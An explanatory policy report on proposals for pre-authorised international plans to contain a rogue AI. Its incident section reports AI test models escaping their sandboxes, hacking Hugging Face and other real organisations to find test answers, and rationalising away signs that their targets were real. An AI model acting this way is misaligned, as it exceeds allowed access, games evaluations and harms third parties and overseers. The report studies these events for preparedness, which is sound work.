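# Proposals for pre-authorized international playbooks to contain a rogue AI

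## What a rogue AI emergency is and what has happened so far

An international playbook for rogue AI is a written plan, agreed before any emergency, for stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has escaped its operators and spread across borders. It would state which events start a response, who decides, what each company and government does, and how the response ends. Pre-authorization would speed up the response, because the parties would permit specific actions in advance, with the permission taking effect once set conditions are met. As of December 2026, no complete playbook is in force. Scientists and think tanks have proposed parts of one, and lawmakers have written a few parts into draft bills.

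A rogue AI is a system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. The objection has some merit, since the word suggests a mutiny and nothing like that has happened. But the definition doesn't require a motive, so it covers a program that uses another company's servers to pursue a test score, provided its operators neither want this nor have control of the program.

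### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary failure

Policy papers mostly use the term "loss of control", but they disagree about what it covers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, applies it to situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, instead applies it to situations where nobody has control of one or more general-purpose systems and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's definition.

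RAND defines loss of control by what oversight failed to prevent and how bad the result could be, while the Report defines it by how hard it would be to regain control. If an AI agent escaped supervision for a weekend, did real damage, and stopped when someone ended the job, that would arguably be a loss of control under RAND's definition, depending on how one reads "potentially catastrophic", but clearly not under the Report's. A shutdown bill now before the US House is broader than either definition. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as covering a risky action that the developer did not intend.

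The Report's wording seems to fit an emergency plan better, because an incident that the developer can end alone does not need several governments. Its drawback is that responders may learn that control is hard to regain only by trying and failing, which uses up the early hours. A workable definition, drawn from both wordings, is that loss of control occurs when human oversight no longer constrains an AI system and regaining control is very costly or impossible.

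Gruetzemacher further divides the recoverable cases into adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental loss of control, in which no system does. Accidental loss of control could occur, for example, if many systems interact faster than people can supervise them, or if people come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer agree to switch it off.

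Misuse is a separate problem because a person wants the harm, so there is somebody to arrest and usually an account to close. From outside, it can look very similar to a rogue AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who set AI agents to work inside a hacked cloud account and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. No operator handled the troubleshooting, but the agents were still doing what their user wanted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers similar operations over eight months, along with scams, surveillance and influence campaigns.

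In an ordinary failure, an AI system does its job badly. The legal blog Inside Privacy, summarizing the 2026 Report, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. These failures can hurt people, but the operator can still switch the system off.

### What a model needs in order to run

An AI model is software that runs only while several physical and commercial conditions hold. Every containment measure acts on one of those conditions.

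| What the model needs | What it is | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The file of numbers that training produces; anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model | The developer, if the model is closed; anyone who has downloaded it, if the developer has released the weights |
| Chips | Specialized processors in data centers | Cloud providers (companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out computing power), and developers with data centers of their own |
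| Power | Electricity for the chips and their cooling | Utilities, grid operators, and data centers with their own generators |
| Network access | The connection through which the model reaches other machines | Whoever runs the local network, and beyond it the carriers, which move internet traffic between networks |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts | The services that issue them and can revoke them |

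As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains, a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers at once, so no single switch would stop it. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" for such a system: data centers, networks, power, robots and factories. Robots and factories matter mainly for a system that would have to maintain its hardware without people. In Gruetzemacher's view, all five are necessary at global scale, but some of them could be enough to keep a system going in one region.

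A model's weights are hard to contain because they can be copied. Cutting the power to one data center stops the model there but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, other copies already exist, quite possibly in another country.

The literature separates two stages of a response. Containment means stopping an AI system from operating freely or spreading, without necessarily removing it. Neutralization means removing the threat so that responders can safely lift the containment. Gruetzemacher insists on that order because restoring the network while the threat remains would undo the containment. Neutralization could be much harder than containment if the system is adversarial, since the system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once the restrictions ease.

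### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It ran them in an isolated environment with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect their full ability. According to the disclosure that OpenAI (2026) published on July 21, the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

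Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected it. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and told law enforcement. They knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked them, but not whose it was or which model powered it, so at that stage they could not have told whether the attack was a loss of control or a crime.

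OpenAI was slower. Its later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to between July 11 and July 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until July 19. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face's public announcement, OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face, informed the company and began containment.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the next day agents found another way to the internet. This is a small example of what Gruetzemacher warns about, since OpenAI had closed one route but two days later was again running the models that had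 been looking for routes.

Hugging Face expelled the agents from its servers, and OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. OpenAI's measures come close to neutralization in the strict sense, and it could take them alone because it held the weights. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it would contact the owners directly. Neither company's disclosure describes any step that required a foreign government, and the two companies coordinated directly through their security teams.

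When Hugging Face staff fed the attack logs to leading commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

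### The test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it made public on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. The models broke into three real organizations.

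One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another put a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. The third model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day its review began, and notified the victims on July 27. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

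The next report came from Meta, which said on August 5 that one of its models, also in an Irregular test with unintended internet access, had exploited a weakness in an outside service (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had already described, denied that it was a "sandbox escape", and said no issues remained open. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

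Google was the last of the three AI companies to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. The model stopped once it had identified its targets as real companies. According to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google informed all three targets, said they had suffered no damage, and did not regard the behavior as misalignment, meaning a fault in the aims or dispositions the model acquired in training.

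Google may be right about Gemini, but Anthropic took a similar view of its own cases in July, calling them closer to an operational failure, and changed its mind six weeks later. Its second report, on September 9, added a fourth incident, from January, and found that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly to finish the task. Anthropic also reran the case in which the model had stopped by itself, and in most reruns the model continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

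None of these cases called for a cross-border response, as far as the public accounts show. The developers have not named the victims, so it is hard to say whether any of them was abroad. In one further incident, the tester and the developer were in different countries, but they were already working together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it with internet access deliberately enabled. The institute reported this on August 4.

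Slow detection is probably the most worrying part of the record for anyone planning to respond within hours. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that she was "taken aback by how long it took them" and that the developers had not been watching in real time. Hugging Face is the only victim in these disclosures known to have caught the intrusion itself.

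### How far this is from an emergency, and who would handle one

None of these systems sustained itself or spread while people tried to stop it. To do that, a model would need a copy of its weights on hardware its developer did not control, a way to pay for or steal that hardware, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down. Sourbut (2026) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, reporting that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments but that full escape remains hypothetical. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to copy themselves out, coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents came closest to full escape, since they coordinated and used outside accounts to relay traffic and store data. But they were looking for test answers, and OpenAI could switch them off once it knew what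 they were doing. By the International AI Safety Report's definition, no loss of control has yet occurred.

The incidents changed the politics anyway. Two members of the US House announced their shutdown bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that the country could not wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. In all these cases, American officials were dealing with American companies. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments are increasingly uneasy about Washington's hold over models that the whole world uses, and that the US secretary of state asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

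The Hugging Face incident was manageable because the victim had a capable security team and the developer held the weights and wanted to help. Containment would be harder without such a developer. If copies of a model were running on rented chips in three countries, using credentials stolen from a fourth, cloud providers, carriers and authorities under several legal systems would all have to act before the copies moved. Gruetzemacher observes that states facing a system entrenched in this way must either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for analyzing such an event and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommended closer international coordination among developers, government departments and the national AI safety institutes. As of December 2026, no government, company or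 international body is responsible for coordinating that response.

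## Proposals from scientists and think tanks

Most ideas for filling this gap come from outside government. Between September 2024 and September 2026, scientists and research institutes published several proposals that touch on questions a playbook must settle. They contain a good deal on preparation, much less on who would give an order, and almost nothing on how an emergency would end.

### A global contingency plan

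The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Western and Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. According to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the scientists spent the first half of the event on a joint statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

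IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each state set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These national authorities would then develop a global contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of preparations, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting. States could enforce these measures by, for example, making access to their markets depend on compliance.

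The closest the statement comes to defining a tripwire is its "early-warning threshold", a level of ability at which a model may be close to crossing one of the red lines IDAIS set at an earlier meeting in Beijing. Below the threshold, a developer would need to do only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to make a quantitative case that the system is safe, and a state could require independent experts to approve that case before further training or release.

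A threshold like this is based on what a model can do, so it would apply before anything had gone wrong. It is a sensible way to decide which models need extra care, but a poor way to detect that a model has already escaped. A capability tripwire might have led OpenAI to watch its July 2026 test more closely, but it would not have revealed that the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers.

The Venice participants also suggested automatic checks that would safely shut down a model if someone ran it in an environment outside its intended scope. These checks would act as a circuit breaker, an automatic and quickly reversible stop triggered when a system passes a preset limit. They are the only containment measure in the statement. It calls for a contingency plan but does not specify what else the plan would contain, who could invoke it, or when the emergency would be over. These omissions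 are understandable, since scientists from rival powers had to accept every sentence.

IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss misalignment, and its list of dialogues, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, shows none after that. One of the Venice conveners, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the group's work in making policy. It is hard to check how much influence the group had. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report that Chinese authorities now see AI incidents as a potential source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. They also find that China's rules require assessments and incident reports, but that its mechanisms for emergency preparedness remain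 underdeveloped. They want developers to fill the gap by committing to safety policies in advance.

The most complete outline is probably Jon Truby's, set out in two opinion articles for TIME. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* warns that the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that people might learn only later, or never, that AI had played a part. The other article, as summarized in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and one authorized channel for communication and containment. Truby bases the framework on existing principles of international law, such as the duty to prevent harm across borders.

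These items could serve as the headings of a playbook. The single channel is the most debatable one. Truby thinks separate reactions by individual countries and companies would be dangerous, and he may be right about a system that is actively resisting. In July 2026, however, Hugging Face closed the way in and revoked credentials before it knew whose agents it was fighting. Having to go through a UN channel first would have given the agents longer on its servers. A workable version would presumably let victims defend their own machines at once and reserve the shared channel for measures that affect other people's machines.

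### Deciding that an emergency has begun

Any plan needs a rule for when to use it. In a RAND report, Somani and colleagues found that no clear threshold exists. They attribute this partly to AI companies, whose published safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalation. Researchers also disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can modify and run the model without being monitored.

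The RAND team recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would write escalation protocols and practice them in regular exercises. Governments would track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making incident reports mandatory. An escalation protocol might have mattered on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. A written rule on which alerts stop a test would have left less to their judgment.

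Somani and colleagues are cautious about containment. They ask developers to prepare measures that are rapid and flexible, and they regard firewalls, malware detection and similar tools as essential but possibly insufficient. Containment could fail altogether if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Their recommendations are mostly addressed to developers and governments, who would have to set the threshold themselves. (RAND has also studied the most extreme measures against a rogue AI, in separate work.)

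*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviews existing definitions of loss of control. The two with the broadest expert input differ on whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves that possibility open, while the International AI Safety Report suggests that there is no clear way back. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a far broader definition, which includes a system that deviates from its operators' rules and would therefore cover a good deal of everyday misbehavior. Stix and colleagues worry that, without a usable definition, people will "cry wolf" over minor events and make the serious threat look fanciful.

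Their answer is to separate degrees of loss of control. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a chart by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Economic impact served as a proxy for both. From this they derived three categories, whose boundaries they describe as inexact:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
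- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is permanent and as severe as it could be, as in human extinction.

An international playbook seems useful mainly for bounded loss of control. Operators can usually handle a deviation themselves, and containment is no longer possible in a strict loss of control. The intrusions of July 2026 were probably deviations, because the companies have reported little lasting damage. But responders have to choose a category during the event, and persistence in particular may be clear only in hindsight.

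Apollo's playbook is mostly about prevention, despite its title. Stix and colleagues look at three things that people can control without understanding a model's inner workings: the deployment context (the system's job and environment), the system's affordances (the resources and opportunities available to it), and its permissions (what it may do with them). For each affordance, deployers would ask whether the task requires it, work out every action it makes possible, and limit it as far as they can. They would also grant only the permissions the system needs to do its job.

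In Stix and colleagues' scheme, the trigger is a decision to deploy an AI system, and the response is to withhold access. The restraint has no planned end. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something set it off. An ordinary malfunction might do so, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger. Preparedness would then mean permanently preventing that vulnerability from leading to a loss of control, through monitoring, testing, limits on deployment and emergency plans that are "wide-reaching" and "easy-to-enact".

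The advice about affordances fits the Anthropic tests well, because the models there were accidentally given an internet connection, but it fits the OpenAI case less well, because those agents found their own way out. Limiting access could make emergencies rarer, but a system that has taken access for itself is already acting outside its permissions.

A commentary on Australia's preparations in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that governments should not handle AI incidents under their cybersecurity plans. If a model evades its operators and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behavior, not necessarily from someone compromising a system. A cyber plan would then leave it unclear who is in charge and bring in the wrong people. The commentary adds that most of the AI developers and data center operators Australia would need do not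 know its emergency managers, and that they should meet before a crisis.

The last point is hard to dispute, but the case for a separate plan is weaker than it looks, because security teams handled the Hugging Face intrusion with standard methods. A cyber plan that adds AI developers and data centers to its contact list might be enough for incidents of that size.

### Powers and agreements prepared in advance

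Two groups have described in more detail what governments would need to have ready. The Future Society, a nonprofit, runs the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law. In December 2025 the meeting included a closed session in London for 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which The Future Society published in February 2026, collects ideas that gained notable support at the session, although the participants did not adopt them as a consensus.

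The Future Society argues that response capacity exists "on paper only". Many organizations have incident plans but have never tested them, whereas aviation and nuclear power require regular exercises. It therefore recommends that governments require major developers and deployers to show that they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system to the public. Companies would install circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set level of risk. Governments would create emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, defined leadership roles and access to the necessary resources, because, according to The Future Society, "ambiguity about authority during times of crisis wastes critical time".

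That recommendation on emergency powers comes close to describing a playbook. It includes a trigger, a leader and a set of powers, and elsewhere The Future Society asks for recovery plans and reviews that identify an incident's root causes. But the recommendation does not define the trigger threshold with a number or test, or specify which person or office would lead. The participants also did not settle whether an incident report should automatically lead to action by a regulator or only be recorded as evidence. On its website, The Future Society notes that California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but that "reporting is not response". It adds that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

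Chatham House (2026), the London foreign policy institute, assumes that governments will agree on little until a crisis forces them to. Its March report recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements that states can use when a crisis comes. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbon gases. The United States had led the drafting of a full text years before other countries were ready to accept it, so they agreed relatively quickly once they were ready.

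Chatham House explains that to work this way, a draft needs a fixed core that covers the main obligations and how states would carry them out, plus interchangeable modules so that governments can fit it to the crisis. It should rely on existing enforcement mechanisms. The draft would include pre-agreed red lines, and crossing one would activate a protocol. International organizations could prepare their own protocols, which they could use without waiting for a new treaty.

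Chatham House suggests leaving the hardest questions, including enforcement, the sharing of burdens and limits on sovereignty, until states approve the agreement and bring it into force. This makes drafting easier, but the same questions would delay a response if a rogue AI were running in three countries. The Kigali text was ready for years and still needed a final negotiation. A good draft could shorten such a negotiation to weeks or perhaps days, which would be valuable for governing AI after a crisis. But a response within hours requires permission that is already in place, and a draft gives none until governments adopt it.

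Of all the proposals, Chatham House's domestic one most resembles pre-authorization. It recommends that each government create contingency powers in advance, which would take effect automatically under "specific, pre-defined" trigger conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly on reasonable grounds, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, and open international channels for intelligence and technical help. Courts would limit these powers, and strict transparency rules would guard against misuse. Chatham House leaves each government to decide what the trigger is and which official may act on it.

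It also asks developers to build kill switches into their systems, as well as circuit breakers, its term for safeguards that interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output. Both depend on the developer's own software, so someone running a stolen or published copy of the weights elsewhere could leave out the kill switch.

The two organizations disagree about the national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Chatham House would give them formal roles in a crisis because they have the expertise and already work with the leading companies. The Future Society would leave enforcement to regulators. It points out that companies give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily, and might stop if the institutes could punish them. That access is clearly useful, since the UK institute reported the unauthorized actions of Claude Mythos 5 in August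 2026. One way to use the institutes' expertise and keep their access would be to have an institute judge whether the trigger conditions hold and some other official give the order.

Chatham House proposes cross-border rapid-response teams of technical experts, drawn at first from allied countries that already share intelligence. It suggests that the international network of safety institutes host the teams, and considers this the most feasible route at present. That may be true, but a team of allies would have little standing to ask for a shutdown in a Chinese data center.

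### Incidents between the United States and China

The proposals that address this gap directly come from a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival countries meet without formally representing their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held such talks on AI since October 2019. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, there had been 14 rounds by June 2026, with results including three joint reports on terminology.

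In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The proposals address cases in which AI disrupts the command of nuclear weapons or carries out a military cyberattack. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the attack.

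Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would add explicit red lines against AI systems that choose by themselves to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, because otherwise they could sign the same text and allow quite different degrees of autonomy. Drafters of a rogue AI playbook in two languages will face the same difficulty when they define its triggers.

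Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI reacted automatically to suspicious activity, the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, a government could tell its rival that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Xiao Qian, writing for the Tsinghua center in June, likewise called for stronger communication channels on major AI incidents, because governments may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

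AsiaOne also reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has serious doubts about hotlines. In February 2023, Chinese officials did not take American calls about a suspected spy balloon. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which could take days. Deciding the wording of a first message in advance might help, since a duty officer could then speak without asking for instructions.

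A government using a hotline can also share only what it knows. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead of Hugging Face on July 11, the US government could hardly have explained the intrusion, because OpenAI itself took more than a week to connect it to its agents. During that first week, an American official could honestly have said only that the government had not ordered an attack. That would have been useful to say, but it would not have stopped the agents.

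The two experts want to prevent an accidental war. Their proposals would not contain the AI system that caused the alarm, because they do not cover shutting it down. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the September summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement.

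The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that official talks could produce a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and stolen models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

### How the proposals compare

The Venice statement and Truby's articles call for a plan and list some headings for it. The RAND, Future Society and Chatham House reports describe parts of such a plan, and the US-China experts describe one part in some detail. Apollo's playbook mostly covers the period before an emergency. None names the office that would order containment or authorizes any action in advance.

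| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What the parties do | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDAIS, Venice statement | Severe incidents; capability thresholds for extra safety checks | National authorities, which an international body brings together | Register models, report incidents, write a global contingency plan | Not covered |
| Truby | Warning signs and crisis triggers, still to be set | A UN-backed framework with one authorized channel | Shutdown measures, not specified | Not specified |
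| Somani and colleagues | Criteria that governments and developers would agree on | Mainly developers, under their own escalation protocols | Rehearse, report, prepare rapid containment | Not in the recommendations |
| Stix and colleagues | A decision to deploy an AI system | Policymakers and those who deploy the system | Limit affordances and permissions; keep emergency plans ready | No end point, since the restraint is continuous |
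| The Future Society | Explicit thresholds, still to be set | Leaders whom each government would designate | Emergency powers, drills, circuit breakers | Recovery plans and root-cause reviews |
| Chatham House | Pre-defined conditions and red lines, still to be set | National governments, with safety institutes as technical authorities | Data demands, temporary restrictions, shutdowns, international channels | Restrictions are temporary, but no test for lifting them |
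| Sisson and Jiang, for Brookings | An AI incident that a rival could mistake for an attack | Humans in each government | Explain the incident over a hotline | Not covered |

The gaps in the last column matter because a cloud company that shuts down a customer's machines needs to know when it may turn them back on, and a government will be slower to agree to a measure if it does not know how it will end. Gruetzemacher's framework, which has separate stages for containment and neutralization, at least allows restrictions to be lifted once the threat is gone.

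The proposals lack decision-makers partly because of who wrote them. A think tank can recommend that someone have the power to order a shutdown, but only a government can grant that power, and only a company can sign a contract binding itself to comply.

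## What governments have agreed so far

Governments have made some promises about AI incidents, but a promise to hold meetings is a long way from permission to shut down a data center. It helps to separate four levels of commitment:

- **Talking:** governments exchange views and owe each other nothing in an emergency.
- **Notifying:** a government tells another that an incident has happened.
- **Consulting:** governments work out together what is going on and what to do about it.
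- **Authorizing action:** a government pre-authorizes a specific step, such as suspending a customer's rented machines.

A response within hours needs authorization, but the United States and China have gotten no further than a channel for notifying each other, which may not be running yet.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington wanted to manage AI's security risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*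 attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed, so an emergency line would need a permanent office to support it.

China and the US resumed talks on AI in 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session took place in September, during a round of trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own summary of what they had agreed.

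ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of what they agreed. In the White House version, the countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The version from China's State Council is almost identical but has "AI" in place of "SI" and "in November" in place of "by November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use that term.

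This is probably just branding, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The wording could still cause trouble if a duty officer had to decide whether a fairly ordinary AI agent that had escaped counted as an "SI incident".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the fullest public description of the channel. Before the summit, he spoke of notifications about AI incidents that could affect national security, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). In a speech on November 10, he said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) adds that he expected the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to cover methods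 for testing advanced models before release. He did not say when the channel would start or how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place, but Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation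 should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. A November 24 commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), still described the session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met in the last days of November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

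EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert. The accounts from Shenzhen don't include these details either. The rules may exist in private, but as of early December the public evidence showed only an agreement to build the channel.

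The Chinese side seems to know what is missing. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and listed what the November session could settle. The governments would define a major risk and decide which model behaviors count as a serious loss of control. They would also agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. Finally, they would agree on what happens if a government fails to report, which would make reporting mandatory.

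Even deciding what to report is difficult. According to TechSpot, which cites unnamed sources, American forces prepared in the spring of 2026 to board a Chinese ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely suggested that it carried material for a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found that a chatbot had produced the claim. The incident could have started a war, but a channel limited to loss of control would not cover it because no AI had escaped.

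Some American experts hope for more than alerts. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Joint monitoring would be close to consulting each other. Authorizing action looks much further off, at least while Trump is president. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

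### China's emergency framework

China has done more at home than it has agreed to abroad. Zhang and colleagues trace its domestic policy to early 2025. In February, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". In April, Xi told the Politburo that the country needed systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

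Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a guide that applies them to generative AI:

1. **Prevention and preparedness:** companies that provide AI services invest in emergency measures before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** they watch continuously for incidents, preferably with automated checks on what goes into and comes out of a model.
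3. **Response and rescue:** they act quickly on an emergency once they have identified it.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** they assess how well they responded.

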